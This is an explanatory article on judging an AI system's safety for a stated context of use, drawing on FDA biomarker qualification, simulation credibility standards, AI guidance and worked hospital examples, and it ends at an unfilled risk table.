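# Evaluating an AI System's Safety for a Specific Context of Use

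## Context of use and fitness for purpose

Evaluating an AI system for a specific context of use means judging whether it is safe enough for one stated job, given who uses it, what inputs it receives and how its output is checked. The approach comes largely from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has run a formal process of this kind for biological markers since 2007. It later extended the same reasoning to computer simulations and, in a January 2025 draft, to AI models. AI developers more often run a new model through a standard set of tests and publish the scores, which customers then take as a guide to the model's safety for their own uses.

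### Why safety belongs to a system in use

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, no one can answer, or even meaningfully ask, a question about a model's safety without specifying the context in which people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information. But the text of such an email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment, as an honest colleague's email might. The harmful part is the attachment or the linked web page, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. A developer could therefore only prevent a model from ever writing phishing emails by preventing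 it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They make the same point about disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading frame afterwards.

They allow exceptions for material that is objectionable however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images. Their first version also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent. They withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented, which makes it another case of missing context.

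A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, makes the case that some safety measures do belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor write that training models to refuse harmful requests is not useless. It also mixes two questions. Where to put a safeguard is an engineering choice, and the model is often a sensible place. How much protection the safeguard gives still depends on what people do with the model. (Some risks may attach to a model in almost any use, and those are harder to fit into this picture.)

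A more serious limit is that the essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they set aside the case of people who rely on a flawed model for medical or legal advice, where they write that studying models makes sense. But that is close to the case a medical regulator cares about most, in which an honest user acts on a wrong output. Context matters in this case too, but for a different reason, which drug regulation shows better than phishing does.

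The FDA approves a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects when doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea around 1960. In 1998 the FDA approved the same compound for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from anyone who is or might become pregnant. The agency weighed benefit against danger for a particular group under particular controls, and the trials behind an approval are evidence about that group. Similarly, one can measure that a model gives wrong answers 2% of the time, at least on a given set of questions, but whether that rate is tolerable depends on what people do with the answers and who catches the mistakes.

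### Basic terms

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines harm as injury or damage, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft the medication instructions that patients take home. A wrong dose in a draft is a hazard, and a patient being poisoned is the harm. The risk is probably much lower if a pharmacist reads every draft before it goes out than if the drafts go straight to patients, although the hazard is the same in both cases.

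That example also needs a distinction between the model, which is the trained network, and the system, which is the product around it, with its instructions, tools, filters, interface and human checks. In its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), FDA asks companies to respect this distinction where a person works alongside the model, by evaluating the performance of the two together rather than the model in isolation.

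FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), a guideline on modelling and simulation, distinguishes verification, validation and applicability assessment. Verification checks that the code has no errors, the equations in the software match the intended ones, and the calculations are accurate. Validation compares the model with data and existing knowledge to find out how well it performs. Applicability assessment covers whether the data and the model are adequate for each intended use. A simulation that is free of bugs and agrees closely with data from adults could pass verification and validation but still be a poor basis for choosing a child's dose.

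Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in another sense, for the data they use to compare candidate models and adjust settings during development. The FDA calls these tuning data and avoids the word "validation" for them. The distinction matters because a developer who has used a dataset to pick the best of several candidates can no longer treat the score on that dataset as independent evidence.

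A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A general benchmark, which isn't designed for a particular deployment, lets people compare models with little effort, but it doesn't establish how the scores relate to any specific job.

### How the FDA qualifies a biomarker

Context of use and fitness for purpose took their regulatory form in work on biomarkers. A biomarker is a measurable characteristic, such as the level of a protein in the blood or the size of a tumour on a scan, that indicates a normal process in the body, a disease process or a response to a treatment. The FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) keep a common glossary for the field, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016).

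In that glossary, a context of use is a statement that fully and clearly describes how people are to use a tool for developing medical products and what purpose the use serves in development or regulatory review. Fit for purpose is the conclusion that the validation behind a biomarker, or behind a measure of how patients feel and function, is "sufficient to support its proposed use". Somebody has to judge whether the evidence is enough for that use, so fitness can't be measured from the biomarker alone. If the use changes, somebody has to make the judgment again, even if the evidence is the same.

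Qualification is the official version of that decision. When the FDA qualifies a biomarker, it concludes through a formal process that drug developers can rely on the biomarker to have a specific interpretation and application within the stated context of use. Any drug programme can then use the biomarker in that context. According to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*, the FDA set up the process in 2007, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 turned it into a three-stage pathway. AgencyIQ also reports calls to reform the process because it is slow.

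Each application covers only one context. The FDA's *Context of Use*, a page for companies seeking qualification, shows how narrow a context can be. One of its examples is a safety biomarker for detecting acute drug-induced changes in the kidney tubules of male rats. That qualification does not cover use in human patients or female rats. The biomarker might work well in both, but the FDA has drawn no conclusion about either.

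Two more of the agency's examples come from asthma, and they show that the same disease and the same kind of trial can involve two different contexts of use. One biomarker picks out patients who are more likely to respond to a new drug. The other picks out patients who are more likely to be hospitalized during the trial. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group would call the first predictive and the second prognostic. A company can support a prognostic claim by following patients with asthma and seeing whose disease gets worse. A predictive claim needs more than follow-up data on hospital stays, however large the study, because the company has to show that the drug has a different effect in people with the biomarker than in similar people without it.

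Fitness for purpose also comes in grades. Drug trials sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, a biomarker that stands in for what patients actually care about, such as living longer. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group sorts surrogates by the strength of the evidence behind them, and each grade supports a different decision:

| Grade of surrogate endpoint | Evidence behind it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
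| Validated | Clear mechanism, plus clinical data giving strong evidence that it predicts a specific benefit | Marketing approval in a defined context, with no further study to show the benefit directly |
| Reasonably likely | Strong rationale from mechanism or epidemiology, but not enough clinical data | Accelerated approval, for which the FDA has required confirmatory trials after the drug goes on sale |
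| Candidate | Still under evaluation | Neither kind of approval yet |

In the middle row, the FDA accepts weaker evidence because the drug meets a serious need and because it expects further trials to follow. In effect, it sets the standard of proof by considering the whole decision, including the consequences of being wrong. Later work on biomarkers has followed the same pattern. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Preliminary Policy Roadmap Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026) reports that the evidence people in the field expect depends on the context of use, the disease and the level of decision risk, among other things. It also reports recurring difficulty in moving a biomarker from a supporting role to one on which a decision depends.

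### Matching the depth of validation to the purpose

A laboratory has to measure a biomarker before anyone can interpret it, and the measurement procedure (the assay) needs its own validation. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls this analytical validation. It establishes that a test's technical performance, such as its accuracy and precision, is acceptable, but not that the test is useful. Clinical validation covers whether the test acceptably identifies or predicts what it is meant to. An assay can measure a protein accurately even if the protein has nothing to do with the disease. Similarly, an AI safety benchmark can score answers with perfect consistency and still measure something other than safety.

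*Fit-for-Purpose Method Development and Validation for Successful Biomarker Measurement* (Lee et al., 2006) proposed that laboratories match the depth of analytical validation to the intended use of the data. A limited, exploratory validation is enough for a company that only wants a hint about which experiment to run next. If the same measurement will later help to choose a dose or support an application to a regulator, the laboratory validates it further. This approach saves money on the many biomarkers that never get past the exploratory stage, but a company may forget to do the further validation when the use changes.

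The trade magazine R&D World describes that trap as a common way for promising biomarkers to fail before reaching the clinic: "researchers validated the assay one way, then tried to use it another." The FDA took up the fit-for-purpose approach in guidance on biomarker assays in January 2025 and issued a further edition, *Bioanalytical Method Validation for Biomarkers*, in April 2026. As BioAgilytix's *Why is Biomarker Assay Validation Different from that of Pharmacokinetic Assays?* explains, the agency recognised in 2025 that assays for biomarkers need different validation from assays for drug concentrations. One reason is that a chemist can test a drug assay by adding a known amount of the drug to blood that contains none, but blood without the biomarker often does not exist. So a checklist that works for drug assays cannot be applied in full to biomarker assays, even within one laboratory.

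### From biomarkers to simulations

Engineers who simulate medical devices face a similar problem. A company might want to use a computer model of a heart stent, in place of some laboratory tests, to show that the metal will not crack, and a regulator then has to decide how much to trust the model. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard for making that judgment, known as V&V 40 after "verification and validation". The company first states the question of interest (the decision that the simulation will inform), then the context of use, and then the model risk, which combines how much the decision depends on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. The higher the model risk, the more evidence the company needs to support the model. In November 2023 the FDA issued its own guidance on the credibility of simulations in device applications, which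 builds on the standard.

Drug regulators followed with *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), or M15. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry associations from around the world write common guidelines, adopted it on 29 January 2026, and the FDA published it as final US guidance on 3 June. M15 covers simulations such as those that predict how a drug moves through the body or how a disease progresses. The FDA acknowledges that some of M15's concepts are modified from V&V 40. Under M15, companies should fill in a table for each question of interest, rating the main elements of risk as low, medium or high and justifying every rating.

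M15's list of methods includes artificial intelligence and machine learning, so it is more relevant to AI than its title suggests. A company that uses a machine-learning model to help answer a question about a drug's dose therefore already has final guidance based on context of use and model risk, whatever happens to the AI-specific guidance.

### The FDA's procedure for AI models

For its January 2025 AI guidance, the FDA drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023 and over 800 comments on an earlier discussion paper, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page. The guidance sets out a seven-step procedure and takes the concepts of question of interest, context of use and model risk from V&V 40. It defines credibility as trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use.

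1. The company defines the question of interest, for example which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation.
2. It defines the context of use, meaning what the model does, how people will use the output and what other evidence they will consider alongside it.
3. It assesses the model risk by combining model influence (the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence) with decision consequence (how serious the result is if the decision is wrong).
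4. It draws up a plan to establish the model's credibility, with a description of the model, its data and its training, and with tests and acceptance criteria that match the model risk.
5. It carries out the plan, ideally after discussing it with the FDA.
6. It reports the results and explains any departures from the plan.
7. The company and the FDA judge whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

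Step 7 gives a company several options if the model is not adequate for its context of use. The company can test more rigorously, add training data, put controls in place, change the modelling approach, or revise or give up the use. It can also bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. This last option doesn't change the model, so a network could fail the assessment and pass it a few months later with the same weights and error rate, because the company had added a laboratory measurement. The FDA explicitly describes model risk as "not risk intrinsic to the model", which is much the same position as Narayanan and Kapoor's.

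The guidance is still a draft. The FDA's page on AI in drug development described it as one in mid-2026, and *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, the FDA's running list for drugs, shows no final version between 12 January and 20 October 2026. It is hard to tell when it might become final. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the commissioner and the chief AI officer both left the agency in 2026, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. Even a final version would only recommend, since FDA guidance is not normally binding.

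In the meantime, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), its counterpart in the European Union, have issued broader advice. Their ten principles for good AI practice in drug development came out on 14 January 2026. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) highlights a risk-based approach over the whole life of a product and adherence to up-to-date standards. Readers looking for these documents may also see the term "super intelligence", which the FDA now uses instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order (FDA, 2026). The new term covers the same ordinary software as the old one.

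The procedure is only partly suited to the AI systems that most people now use. The FDA wrote it for models that produce information for regulatory decisions about drugs, and it excludes drug discovery and office work such as drafting documents. The performance measures that the FDA lists, such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model catches), suit a model that sorts patients into groups or reads the fill level of a vial, because its output can be compared with a right answer. They suit a chatbot's free-form advice much less well. Similarly, ASME developed V&V 40 for models based on physics, whose equations an engineer can check one by one. Nobody can check the learned weights of a large neural network that way, so evaluating one depends more on testing its behaviour.

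Foundation models, the general models on which many different products run, pose another difficulty. When a company builds on a model that someone else trained, the FDA asks it to specify the training dataset and how the developer produced the model. A drug company that pays for access to a commercial language model usually cannot do this, because the large developers do not publish detailed information about their training data. It can still carry out the first three steps, because they require more knowledge of the job than of the model.

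## Describing the context of use

In the first two of the FDA's seven steps, the company writes down the question it wants to answer and then what the model will contribute to the answer. Neither step involves testing. When a company first discusses its plan with the FDA, the agency wants to see at least these two statements, the risk assessment based on them, and a proposal for testing.

### The question and the model's part in it

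The FDA works through both steps with two invented examples. The first is the drug trial in which some participants might go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, but earlier trials showed that some people were at low risk, so the question of interest is which participants are at low risk. A panel of doctors could answer the same question without AI, and the harm from sending the wrong person home would be the same.

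The context of use has two parts, which the FDA calls role and scope. The model's role is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups using their baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Its scope is to determine who goes home, with no other evidence used in that decision. In the second example, a factory fills vials with an injectable drug, and an AI system checks images of every vial for a wrong fill level. This model has less influence on whether a batch is released, because the factory also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before releasing it.

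Scope is easy to leave out. A product page could describe only the system's role, with a phrase like "predicts adverse reactions" or "inspects vials," and omit the other evidence that will go into the answer, such as a clinical trial or a measured sample of vials.

The vial example also shows that "independent verification" can mean several things. A factory that measures a sample from each batch will probably notice a badly adjusted filling machine, because most of the vials will be wrong. It will probably miss a single underfilled vial, so the AI system is in effect the only check on that vial. A description of the context of use should therefore include how much of the output any independent check covers and what kinds of error it can catch.

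### AIM-NASH, a qualified AI tool

One real case is AIM-NASH, a tool developed by the Boston company PathAI. It helps pathologists read liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis and liver cancer. Pathologists score each biopsy for fat, inflammation, ballooning (swollen liver cells) and scarring, and they often disagree. AIM-NASH scores the same features from scanned slides. EMA qualified it in early 2025, and in December FDA (2025) announced that it had become the first AI drug development tool to qualify in the United States. MASH was formerly called NASH, and PathAI now calls the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist.

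EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) includes the context of use that PathAI first proposed and the one that EMA and PathAI agreed on. The first version described AIM-NASH as an "adjunctive tool" that helps the pathologist score biopsies from phase 2 and phase 3 trials, at the start and at later visits. The agreed version is more specific. In it, a single central pathologist uses the tool to decide which patients enter the trial and to judge whether the drug worked. The pathologist confirms that the sample is good enough to read, looks for anything else of note, and then accepts or rejects each score. The slides must come from one scanner model, the Aperio AT2.

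The word "single" matters because EMA describes the usual method in trials as a panel of two readers, with a third to settle disagreements. EMA also calls AIM-NASH a supplement to pathologist review and "not a substitute". The tool does not replace the first pathologist, but a trial that relies on one pathologist with the tool no longer has the second and third readers. PathAI tested the algorithm on its own and then, in a separate clinical validation, under the intended final conditions. AIM-NASH agreed with the panel's scores at least as well as individual pathologists did on scarring and fat, and better than they did on inflammation and ballooning. This is good evidence that the tool is as reliable as one unaided reader, but weaker evidence that a trial loses nothing by giving up the panel.

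Regulators can also set different limits on the same tool. According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the FDA qualified the tool for trial enrolment and for assessing endpoints for accelerated approval, while EMA's wording has no such restriction. PathAI (2025) also notes that the tool is not for diagnostic procedures. A hospital that used it to diagnose a patient would therefore be outside the context of use, even if it scanned the biopsy on the right scanner and had a liver specialist review every score.

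### What a description of an AI system should contain

AIM-NASH takes one kind of image and returns a few grades. A language model can accept and produce almost any text, so the description of its context of use has to specify more. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, illustrates how the same weakness can cause different failures in different products. A general model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the payment system may issue the wrong refund.

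The description starts with the task, which for an AI system means the question of interest and the system's role and scope. It then covers the users and the people affected, who are often not the same. For example, a patient may never see the software that drafted a letter about them. The description also includes the users' training, because a pathologist can recognise an unreadable sample, but a patient usually can't tell when medical advice is bad.

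A description of the inputs needs more detail than the file type. A model that reads typed hospital notes well may do worse on scanned handwriting, and one that answers calm, complete questions well may do worse on a message from a frightened person who leaves out half the facts. The description also needs to list the languages separately, because a system can work well in one and badly in another.

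The entries on autonomy and tools cover what the system can do without prior approval and which records, search engines or other software it can access. The entry on human checks should specify who checks the output, how much of it they check, what information and time they have, and whether they can overrule the system, rather than just state that a human is in the loop.

The exact configuration is the version of the model plus everything around it that affects its behaviour. Singapore AISI lists tools, filters, memory from earlier sessions and connections to outside services among the things testers should reproduce. The configuration also includes the developer's instructions to the model and how users access it.

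Two more fields, excluded uses and foreseeable misuse, set limits. Excluded uses are those for which the developer makes no claim. Foreseeable misuse is what people will probably do anyway, including well-meaning people in a hurry. The same use can belong in both fields, and excluding a use does not justify omitting it from the tests.

### Why configuration matters: chatbots on voting questions

A test of chatbots before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows what can go wrong when people disagree about the configuration. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, which covered seven AI products and 63 closely contested races. The researchers gave the products popular searches copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

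Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that in an October sample of answers to questions about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or misstated a fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A third of answers from Anthropic's chatbot Claude were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter from Microsoft's Copilot and a tenth from OpenAI's ChatGPT.

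According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test ran through its developer interface, which programmers use to send text to the model from their own software. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

The objection is plausible in principle. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* reports that Anthropic adds banners alongside Claude's answers to send users to an outside source of voting information, and that election questions often trigger a web search. An older list of Anthropic's election safeguards also distinguishes between the Claude.ai website, where Anthropic changed the prompt, and the developer interface, where it audited how customers used the model. A tester who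 sends bare questions through the developer interface could therefore be testing the same model in a different system.

But if the results on the website were comparable, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Both sides could be right. A banner doesn't change the answer beside it, so a scorer who grades only the text would count the same mistake on either route, even though a voter on the website also saw a link to better information. Settling this would require error rates for both routes on the same questions and dates, with the same web search setting, and a decision about whether a banner counts as part of the answer.

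The test's autocomplete searches also may not represent what voters ask Claude, since people may type three words into Google but write a whole paragraph to a chatbot. Language made a large difference too. Gardner found that 32% of answers to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A description that lists users only as "voters" would miss this difference between languages.

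### One model, two hospital uses

A hypothetical hospital licenses one language model and builds two products on it. In Use A, the model drafts discharge summaries, the letters that explain a hospital stay to whoever treats the patient next. In Use B, the model tells patients at home whether a symptom needs emergency care.

| Field | Use A (illustrative) | Use B (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | What does the next doctor need to know about this patient's stay and treatment? | Does this patient's symptom need emergency care now? |
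| System's role | Drafts a discharge summary | Asks follow-up questions, then advises calling an ambulance, seeing a doctor within a day, or waiting at home |
| Human checks | The treating doctor compares every draft with the record, corrects it and signs it | None before the patient acts; a nurse reads a sample of conversations the next day |
| Users | Doctors on adult wards, after training on the tool | Adults in the 30 days after they leave hospital, most with no medical training |
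| People affected | Patients, and the doctors and pharmacists who rely on the summary | Patients, and emergency staff if the advice sends them too many people |
| Inputs | Notes, test results and medication lists from one patient's record | Typed messages, often short or vague; no access to the record |
| Languages | English | English and Spanish |
| Autonomy and tools | Can read the record; cannot send letters, order tests or prescribe | Gives advice directly; cannot call an ambulance or book an appointment |
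| Exact configuration | Fixed model version, drafting instructions, web search off, access through the hospital's record system | Same model version, different instructions, a filter that shows the emergency number when a message contains a listed danger sign, access through a phone app |
| Excluded uses | Children's wards; choosing a treatment | Children; pregnancy; mental health crises |
| Foreseeable misuse | Doctors sign drafts they haven't read | Patients ask about a child, or rephrase a symptom until the app tells them to stay at home |

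The trained network is the same in both columns, but very little evidence about one use would apply to the other. To test Use A, the hospital could have the model draft summaries from old records and ask doctors to look for omissions and invented facts. That test wouldn't show how the model handles a patient who writes "chest feels weird" and then stops replying. The difference in human checks also makes Use B much riskier. A nurse's review the next day may help the hospital improve the app, but it comes too late for a patient having a heart attack.

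Writing out the tables also raises decisions that the hospital might otherwise leave to the software, such as whether the app in Use B should have access to the patient's record. With access, the app could treat a fall more seriously if the patient takes blood thinners. But the record may be out of date, which would add a new source of error.

### Intended purpose and operational design domain

The EU AI Act has a similar concept, a system's "intended purpose", which is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider sets it through the instructions and technical documentation, as well as its advertising and sales material. A company therefore can't easily sell a product as a symptom checker while describing it in the manual as a general writing aid.

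An intended purpose differs from a context of use mainly in who decides it. EMA and PathAI negotiated the wording of AIM-NASH's context of use before the agency accepted it, whereas a provider chooses its own intended purpose and then takes on legal duties that depend heavily on that choice. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Use B could well fall under the stricter rules, whatever the underlying model. A hospital that turned a general-purpose system into such a product could also legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties.

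The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must consider the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended purpose. The FDA's first two steps do not address misuse separately. This gap probably matters less when the user is a drug company whose regulator has seen its plan than when the user is a member of the public.

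Engineers of driverless cars use an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system should be able to work. SAE International, the engineering society that publishes the standard levels of driving automation, includes limits on weather, geography, time of day and type of road in its definition. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed and without snow.

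This concept puts more weight on what happens at the boundary. A car about to leave its domain must either prompt a driver to take over or bring itself to a safe stop, depending on its level of automation. A description of an AI system could likewise include a planned response to each limit. For Use B, a message about a pregnancy might lead straight to a nurse's telephone line.

The approach borrowed from driving fits language models less well, however. A car can check its position and often detect rain, but the app in Use B receives only text. It can recognise the language of a message and ask the user's age, but it can't reliably tell when an adult is asking on behalf of a child, or when a patient has left out the most alarming symptom. A passenger's reason for a trip also rarely affects whether the car is driving safely. With a language model, the same answer may be harmless in a student's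 essay and dangerous to a patient, so a list of operating conditions can't replace a statement of the purpose.

### Where descriptions fail

A description can be so narrow that the evidence is sound but nobody can use the product. AIM-NASH is limited to the Aperio AT2 scanner, so a trial site with a different scanner needs access to an AT2. This restriction is probably justified, because scanners can differ in colour and sharpness and a model may be sensitive to both. Restricting Use A to hip-replacement patients on one ward would be harder to defend. A vendor might also test first and then narrow the description to fit the cases that went well. As a rule of thumb, a condition belongs in the description if changing it could plausibly alter the system's performance or the harm from a mistake. With neural networks, judging which conditions meet this test is partly guesswork, since even a change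 in the layout of a record might matter.

Breadth is the more tempting mistake, because a broad description lets a company sell to more customers. "Assists clinicians with documentation" would cover discharge summaries, referral letters, consent forms and insurance claims. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to map the categories of cases in advance and select test cases from each, which is impossible if nobody can list the categories. One way to check a description is to give it to two testers who don't confer. If one tests mostly referral letters and the other mostly insurance claims, the description is too broad to support a single claim of safety. (Some products, such as general chatbots, have uses that no one can list in full, and for them the problem goes deeper than wording.)

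Even a well-written description may not match what people do. Use A relies on the doctor reading the draft, but doctors at the end of a long shift may sign without reading. The hospital can check by recording how long each draft stays open and how often doctors change it. If a typical three-page draft is open for eight seconds, drafts are getting almost no human check, and the hospital should either redesign the work or assess the tool as if nobody reviewed its drafts. Practice may also change after launch, so someone has to check again later.

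Providers of general products can also check their assumptions against actual use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. Such data are much better than guesses about what users want, but they reveal less about rare behaviour. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, or about five in a sample of 250,000. That is too few to show the range of what people might try, so writing the entry on foreseeable misuse also requires people who deliberately look for ways to misuse the system.

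A disclaimer can hide the same mismatch. Suppose the app in Use B tells a patient to wait until morning and adds, "This is not medical advice." The hospital built the app to answer medical questions, and the patient has still received an answer to one. Under US device law, the FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and the circumstances of its sale, as well as from what the company says about it.

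Some stated limits on use do work, usually because something besides the statement enforces them. For example, PathAI excludes diagnosis and supplies AIM-NASH through a platform for clinical trials, where pathologists follow a protocol. For each exclusion, a developer should therefore name the mechanism that enforces it, such as an age check or a transfer to a nurse, and test that mechanism like any other part of the system. For Use B, testers could pose as worried parents and count how often the app gives advice about the child despite the exclusion.

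## Grading the risk of a use

After a company has written down the question of interest and the context of use, the third step is to grade the risk. The grade sets how much evidence the company will need. In its January 2025 draft guidance, FDA defines model risk as the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision that could cause harm. The company rates model influence (the weight of the output relative to other evidence) and decision consequence (the harm from a wrong answer), and combines the two ratings.

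The FDA wants companies to rate model influence and decision consequence independently. To rate decision consequence, a company considers how severe the harm could be and how probable it is, but ignores how it plans to use the model. A doctor's check of the output therefore can't lower the consequence rating, and counts only towards model influence.

Neither rating includes the model's error rate, because the company grades the use before it runs the tests. The grade determines how strict the acceptance criteria should be, and the tests then show whether the model meets them. The FDA may ask for very little information about some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may ask for everything on its list and more.

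### The FDA's two examples

In the drug trial, the model's output alone determines which participants go home after a dose, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction where nobody can treat it properly. The decision consequence is therefore also high, and so is the model risk. The opposite mistake, keeping a low-risk participant in hospital for 24 hours, costs money and disrupts the participant's sleep but doesn't affect the grade.

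Suppose the company changed the plan so that a doctor also assessed every participant, and only those whom both the doctor and the model rated low-risk went home. The decision consequence would still be high, because the reaction is just as dangerous. But the model would have less influence, so the model risk would probably fall to medium.

The FDA's vial example already works this way. Fill volume is critical to the drug's quality. If a vial contains too little, a nurse may be unable to draw up the labelled amount, or may combine several vials to make one dose. Either could lead to a medication error, so the FDA rates the decision consequence as high. Because the factory also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, the FDA rates model influence as low and the model risk as medium.

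The low rating for influence is only partly convincing. Sampling is good at detecting a badly adjusted filling machine but poor at detecting a single underfilled vial, so the model's influence is low for the first kind of error and high for the second. A careful company would grade the model's influence separately for each.

The FDA gives no formula for combining the ratings and leaves the assessment to the company's and the agency's judgement. Its examples cover only two combinations. Citeline's *Guidance Feedback Highlights Outstanding Questions In AI Development* reports that many of the more than 100 commenters on the draft wanted more clarity and more concrete examples.

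### The 2026 grid for generative AI

The draft guidance covers drugs. On 18 August 2026, the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. It followed two meetings of the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, in November 2024 and November 2025. The paper also covers testing and monitoring, but it begins with a grid for grading risk.

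The grid is not yet policy. The FDA's page for its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. The paper contains 26 questions for the public (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away, noting that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later.

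One axis of the grid covers what the software does and how independently. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

- Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a health professional's supervision.
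- Fully autonomous action.

The other axis rates the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A function's position depends on both axes, so autonomous software isn't automatically the riskiest. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, gives further examples from the FDA's paper. Even among functions that only provide information, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department is high.

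Covington describes the grid as conceptually similar to the 2025 model risk matrix, but there is an important difference. Model influence depends on what other evidence goes into a decision, whereas the activity axis depends on how far the software directs or takes action. For example, a device that measures something in a patient's blood but gives no advice is low on the activity axis, yet its model influence is high if there is no other measurement.

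Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is considering placing measurement, signal-processing and laboratory test functions higher on the consequences axis because users often can't verify the results. This probably gives a sensible grade, but it combines how bad an error would be with whether anyone would catch it. The 2025 guidance keeps these separate, which makes it easier to see what adding a check would achieve.

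### What moves a function on the grid

The risk of a use depends heavily on who reads the system's output. A patient may be less able than a clinician to recognise a wrong answer, and a general practitioner less able than a specialist. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to an existing test in US law for software that supports clinical decisions. Part of that test is whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

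Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an AI system's answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend." Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the answer less directive.

The risk can also change during a conversation. A patient might ask what can cause a tight chest and receive a neutral list of causes. Six messages later, the app might say that the cause is probably a strained muscle and that rest will help. A company that graded only the first answer would give this app the wrong risk grade, so the FDA is considering risk over the course of realistic conversations.

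For software that decides how urgently someone needs care, the FDA is considering both underestimates and overestimates of urgency. Sending too few people to hospital delays treatment, while sending too many leads to unnecessary care, anxiety and wasted resources, and over time people may stop trusting the advice.

### Grading the two hospital uses

The hospital can apply the two schemes, with some caution, to its discharge summaries (Use A) and its symptom app (Use B). The 2025 guidance is not about patient care, and software that only drafts documents may not count as a medical device. But a hospital can use the reasoning in both schemes even if it is not subject to either. The grades below are illustrative, and another assessor might reasonably choose different ones.

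| Use | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk | Place on the 2026 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
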